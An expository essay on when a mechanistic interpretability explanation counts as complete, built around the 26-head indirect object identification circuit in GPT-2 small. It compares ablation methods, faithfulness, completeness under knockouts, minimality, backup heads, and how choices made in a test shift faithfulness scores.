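# Standards for when a mechanistic explanation of model behavior is complete

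## What a mechanistic explanation claims, and what could make it complete

Mechanistic interpretability is a field of artificial intelligence research that explains a neural network's behavior by identifying the internal parts and steps that produce it. People design the training procedure, but training sets the millions or billions of numbers that determine what the network computes, so researchers have no blueprint and must work backwards from the trained network. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025) divides this work into breaking the network into parts, describing what each part does, and checking the descriptions.

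By their account, the field has often checked its hypotheses too little and treated them as conclusions. One common method is to collect the inputs that most strongly activate some internal pattern and look for what they have in common. This often yields a plausible description even when the pattern was picked arbitrarily. Annotators studying the language model BERT read very different meanings into the same pattern depending on which collection of text the examples came from. A researcher therefore needs some further standard before accepting a plausible description as the real explanation, let alone a complete one.

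### A language model as a graph

Most of this research concerns language models with the transformer architecture. Such a model takes in text cut into tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives every token in its vocabulary a score, called a logit, for how likely it is to come next. In between lies a stack of layers. At each token position the model keeps a running list of numbers, the residual stream, which starts as an encoding of the token itself. Each layer reads from the residual stream and adds its own output back in. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write the state after layer $\ell$ as a plain sum:

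$$h_\ell = h_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{\ell}\left(\text{Attn}_k + \text{MLP}_k\right)$$

Here $h_0$ is the encoding of the input, and the other terms are what each layer's attention and MLP parts add. The residual stream does no processing of its own, and *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes it as a communication channel between layers. Because its contents are a sum, a researcher can replace a single term and observe the effect downstream.

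An attention head moves information between positions by reading from the residual stream at one token and writing to it at another. The heads in a layer run in parallel, and each adds its output to the residual stream. A multilayer perceptron (MLP) layer transforms the information at each position separately. GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model studied in much of this literature, has 12 layers with 12 attention heads each.

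A model can be drawn as a graph in which each node is a component and each arrow is a route by which one component's activations reach another. A circuit is a subset of that graph that a researcher claims produces a particular behavior. An interpretation is the accompanying account of what each part of the circuit computes. A circuit is only a list of parts and connections, so one circuit can have many interpretations. Circuits and interpretations are easy to confuse because papers usually present them together.

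### The running task

GPT-2 small, like a competent reader, continues the sentence "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) named this task indirect object identification and tried to explain how the model does it. The model is tiny by current standards, but the review *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) still counts this case among the strongest evidence that mechanistic interpretability works, while acknowledging a substantial gap between it and any account of planning or deception in the largest systems. A standard that cannot settle what counts as a complete explanation for this task is unlikely to do so for planning or deception in those systems.

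"Behavior" needs a measurable meaning first. Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* (2022), from an AI safety research group, defines it as the average of some chosen function over a chosen dataset. For the running task Wang and colleagues generated the dataset from 15 sentence templates, filled with random names, places and objects. Their main function was the logit difference:

$$\text{logit difference} = \text{logit}(\text{Mary}) - \text{logit}(\text{John})$$

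GPT-2 small's logit difference averaged 3.56 over 100,000 sentences. A difference of that size makes the right name about 35 times as probable as the wrong one ($e^{3.56} \approx 35$). The right name was more probable than the wrong one in 99.3% of sentences, but its average probability was only 49%. About half of the probability went to other tokens, which the logit difference doesn't measure. Explaining the logit difference shows how the model chooses between two names, and the explanation could be complete in that respect without showing why the model predicts a name at all.

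The explanation that Wang and colleagues offered is a circuit of 26 attention heads together with the claim that these heads carry out a short algorithm:

1. Identify all the names in the sentence (John, Mary, John).
2. Remove every name that occurs more than once (John).
3. Output the name that remains (Mary).

### Replacing activations

The basic test of such an account is ablation, in which the researcher runs the model as usual but replaces the output of one or more components. Zero ablation replaces a component's activation with zero, mean ablation with its average over some set of inputs, and resample ablation with its value on a different, randomly chosen input.

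Suppose a head signals that "John" is the repeated name. Zero ablation removes everything the head writes. Mean ablation keeps whatever is constant across the averaged sentences and removes what varies. Resample ablation replaces the head's output with its output on another sentence, perhaps one where it signals that "Alice" is the repeated name.

Wang and colleagues chose mean ablation, partly because zero is an arbitrary value and later components may rely on the average as a baseline. They averaged over altered sentences containing three unrelated names, because every sentence in the task dataset repeats a name and an average over that dataset would have preserved the information they wanted to remove. Redwood Research argues for resampling instead, because zero and mean ablation both push the model into states it may never reach in ordinary use. It also argues that the claim under test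 is usually that a component carries no information relevant to the task, not that the model would run just as well without the component.

### Mattering, sufficing, and computing

A researcher who says that a set of heads *S* explains the answer "Mary" may mean that *S* matters to the answer, that *S* is enough to produce it, or that *S* produces it by a particular algorithm. Ablation bears directly on the first two. With *M* for the average score on the task, such as the logit difference, Barez and colleagues define

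$$\text{necessity} = 1 - \frac{M(S \text{ ablated})}{M(\text{full model})} \qquad \text{sufficiency} = \frac{M(\text{all but } S \text{ ablated})}{M(\text{full model})}$$

Necessity is easy to show. Wang and colleagues found that GPT-2 small cannot do the task once they remove every MLP layer after the first, but this doesn't explain how the model picks a name. Sufficiency is a stricter standard, but a sufficient circuit may not be necessary. A network may contain spare parts that take over when the usual ones fail, so removing the circuit can do little harm. According to Barez and colleagues, a circuit is rarely small, necessary and sufficient all at once, and it typically explains 60–80% of the variance in the behavior.

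Neither formula includes the algorithm, so changing the function attributed to each head in *S* leaves both scores unchanged. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) accordingly treats finding the circuit and finding the algorithm as distinct phases of research, and evidence for the circuit does not automatically support a claim about the algorithm.

Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, make the same distinction between causal relevance and causal role, using an example from neuroscience. When experimenters abruptly silence a certain brain region in zebra finches, the birds' singing immediately gets worse. When they destroy the region permanently, the birds recover. The sudden silencing also disrupts downstream circuits, so that experiment alone would give a misleading idea of what the region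 does. Hu and colleagues recommend that researchers state the operation they think a component performs, then work out which downstream quantities should change under an intervention and which should stay the same.

The running task shows how small the difference between a true and a false interpretation can be. Suppose someone claimed that the same 26 heads find the name mentioned last and output the other one. In every sentence of the task dataset, the name mentioned last is also the repeated name, so this interpretation gives the same answers as the three-step algorithm. The two differ only on sentences outside the dataset, for example when an extra sentence about Mary makes both names occur twice. Under the last-name interpretation, this change should not cause mistakes. Wang and colleagues found that GPT-2 small makes many more mistakes on such sentences, which is evidence against the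 last-name interpretation that no ablation score on the original dataset could have provided.

### Matching outputs and matching steps

*A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) distinguishes two kinds of faithfulness. Behavioral faithfulness means that the explanation and the model produce the same outputs. Explanatory faithfulness means that the steps of the explanation also match the model's internal steps. An explanation is explanatorily faithful over a dataset to the extent that the intermediate values it gives for each layer are close to the model's activations at that layer.

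The distinction matters in practice because networks do not always solve problems the way a person would. Sharkey and colleagues mention a small transformer that learned modular addition, the kind of sum one does on a clock face. Someone guessing its method from its outputs might have supposed that it added and carried. That guess would have been behaviorally faithful but wrong about how the network computed its answers. The network had learned a method based on Fourier transforms, which researchers understood only in retrospect.

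Layer boundaries can be the wrong places to make the comparison. Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* that one meaningful step may spread over several layers, and that the same computation can often fit into more layers or fewer. They instead require the description of each part to be detailed enough to reconstruct what that part does, within a stated tolerance. This seems the better criterion, though it leaves the researcher to choose the parts, the tolerance and the test data.

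### Two perfect explanations that explain nothing

Two explanations of any behavior are always available, and both reproduce it perfectly.

The whole network, treated as a circuit, has a sufficiency of exactly 1, since nothing lies outside it to ablate. It is also explanatorily faithful in the strictest sense, because its intermediate values are the network's own. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call the record of everything the network computes on an input the "straightforward explanation". Their companion paper, *Evaluating Explanations* (2025), describes this explanation as valid, causal and falsifiable but not good, in part because it treats every input as a separate case and so unifies nothing. An earlier essay, *What does it mean to understand a neural network?* (2019), made the underlying point that researchers already have a complete description of every function in these systems and still have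 trouble turning it into understanding.

If agreement with the model's outputs were the only standard, a lookup table would beat the three-step algorithm. The table would list the 100,000 sentences on which Wang and colleagues scored GPT-2 small, with the name the model preferred for each. It would match the model every time, including the 0.7% of cases in which the model prefers the wrong name. The algorithm misses those cases because it always gives the right name.

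The table contains no steps to compare with the model's and has no answer for sentence 100,001, so a test of internal steps or of new inputs rejects it. The whole network passes every test except a limit on size, which is one reason some researchers penalize an explanation for its description length, the number of bits needed to write it down. But a size limit would still accept calling a component "a mathematical function", a short description that Gauderis and colleagues observe is valid but trivial. The last-name story is also short, and it is specific, right on every sentence in the dataset and attached to the right heads. A good standard has to reject it too, which requires an experiment whose result depends on the interpretation.

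### The word "completeness"

Published scores for "completeness" are not comparable with one another, because papers use the word for different quantities. Wang and colleagues use it to mean that the circuit and the model continue to perform alike when the same parts are removed from both, which is best called completeness under knockouts. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a work on the theory of deep learning, describes a "completeness test" that replaces everything outside the explanation and checks whether the behavior survives. Wang and colleagues call this faithfulness. Barez and colleagues use completeness to mean the share of the behavior that the identified parts account for, and Gauderis and colleagues call an interpretation complete when every component has an explanation.

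*Sparse Transformer* (2026) uses the word for the performance that remains after ablating the circuit itself:

$$C = \frac{P_{\text{ablated}}}{P_{\text{full}}}$$

where *P* is the probability of the model's answer. A perfect circuit scores 0 on this measure, and the paper's circuit of 11 neurons scores 0.2, a fairly good result. A reader who took the figure for a share of behavior explained would conclude that the circuit had missed four fifths of it.

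In the plain sense of the word, an explanation is complete only relative to a behavior, a dataset and a level of detail. The dataset is probably the easiest to forget. *From Approximation to Emergence* warns that a circuit that explains average behavior may miss a pathway that is active only on adversarial or unusual prompts, and that pathway may matter most for safety.

### The families of test

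Ablation tests score a list of parts. Causal scrubbing simultaneously resamples every activation that may be swapped under a hypothesis. Interchange interventions, part of the theory in *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2025), copy an activation from a run on one input into a run on another and compare the output with a stated algorithm's prediction. Loss recovered measures how much performance survives when a more readable approximation replaces some of the model's computations. Description length counts the bits needed to encode an explanation and its errors. Proof length measures how short a mathematical guarantee about the model can be when it uses the explanation. This measure comes from attempts to combine interpretability with formal verification, an aim that the Alignment Research Center's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* sets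 out.

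## Faithfulness, completeness under knockouts, and minimality

Wang and colleagues scored their 26-head circuit on three criteria, which many later circuit researchers have either adopted or disputed. All three use $F(C)$, the average logit difference when the heads in a circuit $C$ run normally and mean ablation replaces the output of every other head. $M$ is the full model, $K$ is a set of removed heads, and $C \setminus K$ is the circuit without them.

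Faithfulness requires the circuit to score about as well as the model, so this gap should be small:

$$|F(M) - F(C)|$$

Completeness under knockouts requires the two to stay alike when they lose the same heads. For every subset $K$ of $C$, the "incompleteness score" should be small:

$$|F(C \setminus K) - F(M \setminus K)|$$

Minimality requires every head to make a difference in some situation. For each head $v$ in $C$, there should be some $K$ for which this is large:

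$$|F(C \setminus (K \cup \{v\})) - F(C \setminus K)|$$

### Two copies of one mechanism

Wang and colleagues motivate the second criterion with a toy model that contains two identical sub-circuits, $C_1$ and $C_2$, running in parallel. An OR operation joins their results, so the model succeeds if either one works. Suppose that success scores 1 and failure scores 0, and that each sub-circuit is a chain that fails if it loses any head.

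A researcher who finds only $C_1$ gets a perfect faithfulness gap of $|1 - 1| = 0$ while missing half of the mechanism. Removing $C_1$ from both the circuit and the model reveals the omission. The empty circuit scores 0, but the model still has $C_2$ and scores 1, so the incompleteness score is 1.

Adding $C_2$ to the circuit closes that gap, but then each half looks superfluous. Removing one head $v$ from $C_1$ doesn't change the score, because $C_2$ still performs the task. The minimality formula therefore lets the researcher remove a set $K$ first. With $K = C_2$, the remaining circuit scores 1, and removing $v$ as well lowers the score to 0.

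| Circuit | Faithfulness gap | Worst incompleteness score | Minimal? |
|---|---|---|---|
| $C_1$ alone | 0 | 1 | yes |
| $C_1$ and $C_2$ | 0 | 0 | yes |
| $C_1$, $C_2$ and an idle head | 0 | 0 | no |

Minimality is also the only one of the three criteria that can rule out the whole network as an explanation.

*Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) attributes the trouble with redundancy to the definition of causation behind ablation, under which X causes Y only if Y would not have happened without X. When two causes are each enough to produce Y, neither meets this condition, a situation philosophers call overdetermination.

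A preference for small circuits makes the omission more likely. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) shows that the smallest faithful circuit contains only one input to each OR gate, because a second input adds size without improving the score. Which input is kept can depend on the search order or random starting values.

Their remedy is to intervene in both directions. Most search methods start from a normal run and corrupt one activation at a time, so the intact branch of an OR gate hides the loss of the other. Starting from a run on a corrupted sentence and restoring one activation at a time reveals both branches, because either one brings the answer back, but this method misses inputs that only work together. Chen and colleagues combined the two methods on GPT-2 small for the running task and two others. The circuits they found varied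 less between random seeds, and removing them damaged the model more. Faithfulness was about the same as before, so it alone would have given no reason to prefer the new circuits.

### The 26 heads

Wang and colleagues built their circuit by working backwards from the output. They first looked for heads that directly changed the logits, then for heads that influenced those, and so on. For each head they replaced its output with its value on a sentence with three unrelated names, but only along the direct route to the target they were studying. This gave seven classes of heads, shown here with their claimed roles in "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to":

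| Class | Heads | Claimed role |
|---|---|---|
| Duplicate token | 3 | At the second "John", attend to the first and signal the repetition |
| Previous token | 2 | Record at the word after the first "John" that "John" came before it |
| Induction | 4 | At the second "John", use that record to detect the repetition by another route |
| S-inhibition | 4 | At the final "to", steer the name movers away from "John", the subject (S) |
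| Name mover | 3 | At the final "to", attend to "Mary" and raise its logit |
| Negative name mover | 2 | Attend to names in the same way but lower their logits |
| Backup name mover | 8 | Take over the copying if the name movers are gone |

The negative name movers lower the probability of the right answer. Wang and colleagues speculate that these heads make the model's predictions less confident, which would reduce its training loss when those predictions are wrong.

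Like necessity and sufficiency, the three criteria test only the list of heads, not the roles in the right-hand column.

### How the circuit scored

The circuit's average logit difference fell 0.46 short of the model's 3.56, so it reproduced 87% of the full score. This figure is specific to one kind of ablation. It is also an average over sentences, so overshooting on some can offset falling short on others.

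Completeness under knockouts was much harder to check. A set of 26 heads has about 67 million subsets, so Wang and colleagues tested only ten random subsets, each whole class of heads, and sets found by a greedy search, which added heads to $K$ one at a time to make the incompleteness score as large as possible. The random subsets and whole classes had small scores, but the greedy search found sets with scores as high as 3.09.

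That is a serious failure, because after losing the same few heads, the circuit and the model differed nearly as much as the intact model differs from a model with no preference between the two names. The sets the search found also had no obvious meaning. One contained two name movers, two induction heads and a previous token head. Wang and colleagues could not say what their circuit was missing. Because the criterion covers every subset, the circuit fails it if removing even one subset makes the circuit and the model differ greatly.

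The test also cannot show whether the explanation leaves out something important that the MLP layers do. Wang and colleagues knocked out heads but never ablated the MLP layers in these experiments, so the circuit and the model both included the same MLP layers.

On minimality, removing each head changed the score by at least 1% of the original logit difference for some choice of $K$. The evidence was convincing for some heads. With the other three S-inhibition heads gone, removing the fourth could take the score from 1.01 to 0.24. The evidence was marginal for the two weakest backup heads, where removal changed the score from 0.45 to 0.41, and only after the name movers and negative name movers were gone. Wang and colleagues set no threshold for a "large" effect, and 0.04 counts as large only on a generous reading.

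A poor search for $K$ can only make a circuit look less minimal than it is, because a single favorable $K$ is enough to show that a head matters. But it can make the circuit look more complete than it is, because showing completeness under knockouts requires ruling out every unfavorable $K$. If Wang and colleagues had stopped after the random subsets and the whole classes, they would have reported a complete circuit.

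*Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues, 2024) turns similar ideas into statistical tests and applies them to the connections between components. The equivalence test requires the circuit and the model to outscore each other about equally often. The independence test requires the model's performance without the circuit to be statistically unrelated to the full model's performance. The minimality test adds random paths to the circuit and requires each original connection to matter more than most of the added ones.

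Two circuits that programmers had built into small transformers passed all three tests. The circuit for indirect object identification failed all three, and removing about 20% of its connections reduced its faithfulness only slightly. It was still more faithful than random circuits with 90% of the model's connections. The circuit had passed Wang and colleagues' minimality test, but the two results are compatible because Wang and colleagues tested whole heads and could choose a favorable $K$ for each, while Shi and colleagues tested single connections with the rest of the circuit in place.

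### A circuit half the size

Wang and colleagues also scored a naive circuit of 13 heads, which has no backup or negative name movers and only two induction heads and two duplicate token heads. Its faithfulness gap was 0.1, smaller than the full circuit's 0.46. This is probably because the omitted heads have opposing effects, so leaving them all out changes the average very little.

Judged by faithfulness alone, the circuit that omits half of the known heads would therefore look better. The greedy search found similarly large incompleteness scores for both circuits. The full circuit did better only under the random and class-wise knockouts. For example, removing the name movers from the naive circuit leaves it with no heads that copy a name to the output, while removing them from the model barely hurts its performance.

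I think this comparison is more informative about the criteria than the headline 87% is. All the evidence for preferring 26 heads to 13 comes from the effects of removing parts.

### Backup heads

Wang and colleagues had not expected to find backup heads. Most classes in their circuit contained several similar heads, so they ablated all three name movers, the heads that write the answer, together to check whether they had missed any more. The logit difference fell by only 5%, when it should have collapsed without these heads.

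When Wang and colleagues traced direct effects again in the damaged model, they found that other heads had taken over. The negative name movers had also weakened, and one of them now supported the right name. They labeled eight heads as backups, using a 2% cutoff that they admit is arbitrary. Only four of the eight closely resemble name movers in the undamaged model.

In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment in their own setup. Removing the name movers lowered the logit difference from 2.57 to 2.29, while the direct contribution of the eight backups roughly tripled, from 0.57 to 1.68. To check that this increase compensated for the missing name movers, they held the backups at their original outputs while the name movers were removed. The logit difference then fell by a further 0.57.

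The effect also occurs in other tasks and models. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found that knocking out one attention layer during factual recall caused another to compensate. They considered this surprising because models never undergo such damage in normal use and the spare capacity seems to waste parameters. In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) tested individual heads in Pythia-1B on a million tokens of ordinary text. They found that other parts of the model compensated imperfectly for the loss of many later-layer heads.

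Mueller would class backup heads as a case of preemption, in which one cause acts first and prevents another from producing the same effect. Preemption is harder to detect than the OR case. Gong and colleagues prove that a fully dormant backup can match a useless head on the usual measurements of single heads in the intact model (its activation, its effect when ablated alone, and the sensitivity of the output to small changes in it), so no score based on those measurements can tell the two apart.

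Their method ablates each head with the name movers present and again with them removed, then ranks heads by how much the effect grows. It ranked a documented backup above a randomly chosen other head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best conventional score from the intact model.

Gong and colleagues then used this ranking to complete the circuit. With $S$ for the three name movers, they compared how far the circuit and the model fall when they lose $S$:

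$$D(C) = \big|\,[F(M) - F(M \setminus S)] - [F(C) - F(C \setminus S)]\,\big|$$

The circuit without backups had a gap of 0.47, and the documented circuit had a gap of 0.30. Adding the eight top-ranked heads to the circuit without backups reduced its gap to 0.24. Adding eight heads chosen for their large effects after the removal did better, reducing it to 0.18, even though knocking them out was much less like knocking out the documented backups. A good score on one knockout is therefore weak evidence that a researcher has found the right heads.

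### Whether backups belong in the explanation

Completeness under knockouts requires researchers to include every backup. In a LessWrong critique of the three criteria, Niels and Iván call this a debatable design decision. The argument against including them is that nobody removes the name movers in ordinary use, so an account of the backups describes a damaged model that no user will run.

That argument assumes that the backups do little until something breaks. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, dispute this. Instead of deleting a component's signal, they vary it by degrees. The dose $\lambda$ is 1 when the signal is normal, 0 when it no longer favors either answer, and −1 when it favors the opposite one. They then fit the contribution $E$ of each downstream part $r$ with a straight line:

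$$E_r(\lambda) = \text{own}_r + \gamma_r \lambda$$

A part with a steady negative slope $\gamma_r$ contributes slightly more each time the signal weakens slightly, whereas the contribution of a part that switches on only when the signal is badly weakened would stay flat and then jump. In the circuit for indirect object identification, seven of the ten heads the method could be applied to fit the linear pattern, all with negative slopes.

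If that is right, the same coupling operates in every ordinary run, and ablation only makes it easier to see. The backups already contributed 0.57 before anything was removed, which also suggests that they are not dormant. I think this is a good reason to include them, although three of the ten heads did not fit and most of the evidence in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* comes from a different task, judging statements true or false.

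Some researchers now routinely check for backups. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) removed the circuit it had found, ran the same search on what remained, and found almost nothing in any of four models. The paper acknowledges that this doesn't rule out a backup that is spread over many connections or appears only with different data. Removing the whole circuit at once also doesn't show what happens when only some of its parts are missing, and it was partial knockouts that showed that the 26-head circuit was incomplete.

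### Circuits that pass when they should not

Niels and Iván accept the aims of the three criteria but show that the formulas can fail to capture them. Their main example is a model that sums the outputs of three parts. Part $A$ does the whole task. Of the other two, one always outputs −1 and the other +1, so they cancel. Zero-ablating only one of these two makes the sum wrong, and the score drops from 1 to 0.

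| Circuit | $F(C)$ | Faithful? | Complete under knockouts? | Minimal? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\{A, -1, +1\}$ | 1 | yes | yes | yes |
| $\{A\}$ | 1 | yes | yes | yes |
| $\{A, +1\}$ | 0 | no | no | yes |

The first two circuits both get the maximum score, although the larger one includes two parts that together do nothing. The minimality formula removes one part $v$ at a time and compares the scores before and after, so it does not detect when a pair could be removed together.

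The example depends partly on zero ablation. Under mean ablation, which Wang and colleagues used, a part whose output is constant keeps that output, so it would correctly count as irrelevant. But the problem would recur with two parts whose outputs vary from sentence to sentence and still cancel.

The circuit $\{A, +1\}$ is incomplete under knockouts, but removing a part makes it complete. It also counts as minimal even though it works better without the +1, because the formula takes the absolute value of the change, so harm counts as a contribution. Similarly, in the real circuit, removing the third name mover when two were already gone raised the score from 1.91 to 2.11, and the third head passed the minimality test.

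Whether the model counts as minimal also depends on how the researcher divides it into parts. If −1 and +1 count as a single part, removing it changes nothing, so the full model is no longer minimal. Splitting that part in two makes the model minimal again. The finer division hides removable parts here, although one would expect it to reveal more of them.

Niels and Iván also point out that completeness under knockouts includes faithfulness as a special case. When $K$ is empty, the incompleteness score is $|F(C) - F(M)|$. An unfaithful circuit therefore fails both criteria, and the researcher can't tell from the second failure whether anything is missing.

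Gong and colleagues' formula avoids this overlap because it compares drops in score rather than the scores themselves. But it can be too lenient. In another toy model from Niels and Iván, part $A$ does half the task and part $B_1$ does the other half, with $B_2$ as its backup. The circuit $\{A\}$ scores 0.5, and the full model scores 1. Removing $A$ lowers both scores by 0.5, so the drops match and the circuit passes even though it does only half the task.

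A stricter definition of minimality rules out the parts that cancel. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, call a circuit locally minimal if removing any single part breaks it, and subset-minimal if removing any group of parts breaks it. They illustrate the difference with XOR, an operation under which two identical signals cancel. One part of their toy circuit outputs the right answer, and two others output the same irrelevant signal. Removing any one of the three breaks the circuit, but removing both irrelevant parts leaves it working. The circuit is therefore locally minimal but not subset-minimal, and the same is true of $\{A, -1, +1\}$.

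Subset-minimality would remove the backups, though, if it were applied to faithfulness alone. In the OR example, all of $C_2$ can be removed without any loss. The two aims are compatible only if "breaking" the circuit means making it fail completeness under knockouts. Under that rule, the OR circuit has to keep both halves, while $\{A, -1, +1\}$ is reduced to $\{A\}$. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* allows this because its definitions leave open which condition a circuit must satisfy. Checking this kind of minimality requires an even larger search than the one over 67 million subsets, which Wang and colleagues could only sample. Their circuit would already fail the completeness condition, before any test of minimality, because of the sets that the greedy search found.

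## Why one circuit gets different faithfulness scores

Wang and colleagues' 26 heads reproduce 87% of GPT-2 small's logit difference when mean ablation replaces the outputs of the other heads. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, scored the same circuit again with small changes to the procedure, and under some of them the typical score was well above 100%. They list six choices that go into any such test:

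| Choice | Options | Wang and colleagues' choice |
|---|---|---|
| Granularity | Layers, attention heads, neurons or finer features | Attention heads |
| Component type | Nodes, the connections between them, or whole paths from input to output | Nodes |
| Replacement value | Zero, random noise, a mean, or a resampled activation | Mean |
| Token positions | All positions, or only those the circuit specifies | Specified positions |
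| Direction | Corrupt a normal run, or restore a corrupted one | Corrupt a normal run |
| Set | The circuit, or everything outside it | Everything outside it |

Miller and colleagues also compared seven published studies, and no two of them had made all six choices in the same way.

### How the scores moved

Wang and colleagues described their circuit as heads plus the connections between them, but they tested it by ablating heads. This left in place every connection between the circuit's heads, including those with no role in the claimed mechanism. When Miller and colleagues ablated connections instead, the median score rose well above 100%, meaning the circuit favored the right name more strongly than the full model does. The extra connections had evidently been lowering the score. Miller and colleagues find this concerning because ablating connections at the specified token positions is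 the closest test of what Wang and colleagues claimed.

The same choice can move a score the other way. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) searched five Pythia language models for circuits that copy a token from earlier in a sequence. Keeping every outgoing connection of the selected components, rather than only the selected connections, raised the circuits' apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points.

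Accounting for token positions in the test also had no consistent effect on scores. It raised the score for the indirect object circuit, but Miller and colleagues found that it lowered the score for a circuit in a four-layer model. That circuit fills in argument names in the documentation of Python functions, and its discoverers had specified token positions but ignored them in their test. The lower score suggests that the circuit's heads also matter at other positions.

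The indirect object circuit scored lower under resampling than under mean ablation, although the difference was statistically significant only when Miller and colleagues ablated whole heads. The mean ablation score rose steadily with the number of sentences used to compute the mean, and Wang and colleagues had used only about seven per template. Scores were also higher when the repeated name came first, as in the running example, than when the other name did.

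The result expected of a good circuit depends on whether a test ablates or restores activations, and whether it does so in the circuit or in everything else. In a normal run, ablating the circuit tests whether it is necessary for the behavior, and ablating everything else tests whether it is sufficient. In a run on a corrupted sentence, restoring the circuit's normal activations should bring the behavior back, and restoring everything else should not. Restoring the circuit is a looser test of sufficiency than ablating everything else, because the restored signal can pass through components outside the circuit on its way to the output.

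### What to put in place of an activation

Redwood Research, which prefers resampling, also argues that replacing activations with zeros or averages can distort measured performance in either direction. Suppose a model predicts a number, and setting one irrelevant module to its average value happens to raise the prediction. Mean ablation then makes the errors worse on data where the model tends to guess too high, so the module looks useful, but it improves the predictions on data where the model guesses too low.

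Another of Redwood's arguments uses a toy model with three modules, trained with dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the model. The model normally relies on modules 1 and 2, but it learned to use module 3 whenever module 2 is switched off. Zero or mean ablation of module 2 resembles dropout, so module 3 takes over, performance barely changes, and module 2 seems irrelevant. Resampling instead replaces module 2's output with a normal-looking one from a different input. Module 3 stays inactive and performance falls, which correctly shows that module 2 matters. Redwood concedes that the example is somewhat unrealistic, but the backup heads in GPT-2 small show that real models can also compensate for missing parts.

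Resampling can insert a wrong answer as well as remove the right one. Miller and colleagues tested a circuit in Pythia-2.8B that recalls whether an athlete plays football, baseball or basketball. When they mean-ablated the whole model, its accuracy was about 33%, the same as random guessing. With resampling, both the fully ablated model and the circuit scored 0%, because the replacement activations always came from a prompt about an athlete in a different sport. The circuit's score may mean only that information about the wrong sport reached the output by a route outside the circuit. In any case, the circuit's discoverers were trying to find where recall happens, not to isolate a circuit that works alone.

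The two methods also compute different quantities. Let $x$ be what the circuit receives normally, $y$ the activations to be replaced, and $f$ the resulting score. Then

$$\text{mean ablation: } f(x, \mathbb{E}[y]) \qquad \text{resample ablation, averaged over many draws: } \mathbb{E}[f(x, y)]$$

These are equal if $f$ is linear in $y$, which neural networks generally are not.

Miller and colleagues conclude that the right ablation method depends on what the circuit should explain. Zero ablation suits a researcher who wants the circuit to include whatever makes GPT-2 small produce a name at all. Mean ablation over sentences that all call for a name preserves that part of the computation, so it suits a researcher who wants to know only how the model picks between names.

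Miller and colleagues' clearest evidence comes from a tiny transformer compiled from a known program. The transformer outputs the proportion of earlier characters that are "x", and one of its connections carries only the position of each token. Positions are the same for every input, so resampling leaves this information intact and the circuit can omit the connection. Zero ablation destroys the information, so the circuit must include the connection. Earlier researchers had searched for the circuit with resampling but checked the results against the circuit required under zero ablation, so their three search algorithms seemed to recover it imperfectly. When Miller and colleagues used resampling for both steps and had every algorithm work with connections, all three recovered the circuit perfectly.

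A set of prompts has no single correct circuit, even in a model whose program is fully known. Still, zero ablation is hard to defend as a default, because few circuit researchers want to explain everything a component contributes, including its constant output. For most published claims, the choice is between mean ablation and resample ablation, and reporting both would take little extra work.

### Scores above 1 and below 0

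Many researchers now use a normalized score. With $m$ for the average logit difference, $G$ for the full model, $C$ for the circuit and $\varnothing$ for the model with everything ablated,

$$f(C) = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(G) - m(\varnothing)}$$

A score of 1 means the circuit matches the model, and 0 means it does no better than the fully ablated baseline. The score exceeds 1 if the circuit outperforms the model, which can happen when the circuit omits parts that work against the right answer, such as the negative name movers. It falls below 0 if the circuit does worse than the baseline. In *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) found a circuit for addition in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that scored 0.92 on addition but −0.17 on a task about which object is in which box.

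The baseline can greatly change a circuit's score. Suppose the full model's logit difference is 3.5, and the replacement activations come from sentences with the two names swapped, so the fully ablated model scores −3.5. A circuit with no preference between the names has a logit difference of 0, but its normalized score is (0 + 3.5) / (3.5 + 3.5) = 50%. On Wang and colleagues' scale, which divides $m(C)$ by $m(G)$, the same circuit would get 0%.

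Some researchers clip scores to a fixed range. When *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026) measures how much of a behavior an intervention restores, it raises negative values to 0 and lowers values above 1 to 1. This is convenient for statistics but hides overshooting. A circuit that scored 1.5 on every prompt would get a perfect 1, even though it doesn't match the model. Measuring the distance from 1, $|1 - f|$, treats overshooting and undershooting alike.

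The score also depends on whether the averaging is done before or after the division. Suppose the model's logit differences on two sentences are 4 and 0.5, and the circuit's are 3 and 1. Dividing the circuit's average by the model's gives 2 / 2.25, or 89%. Dividing for each sentence first gives 75% and 200%, which average to 138%. Wang and colleagues divided the averages, and Miller and colleagues got substantially higher scores by dividing first.

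Faithfulness scores for some individual sentences reached tens of thousands of percent, and the middle half of the scores spanned up to 50 percentage points. Miller and colleagues infer that the circuit matches the model on average but not on many sentences.

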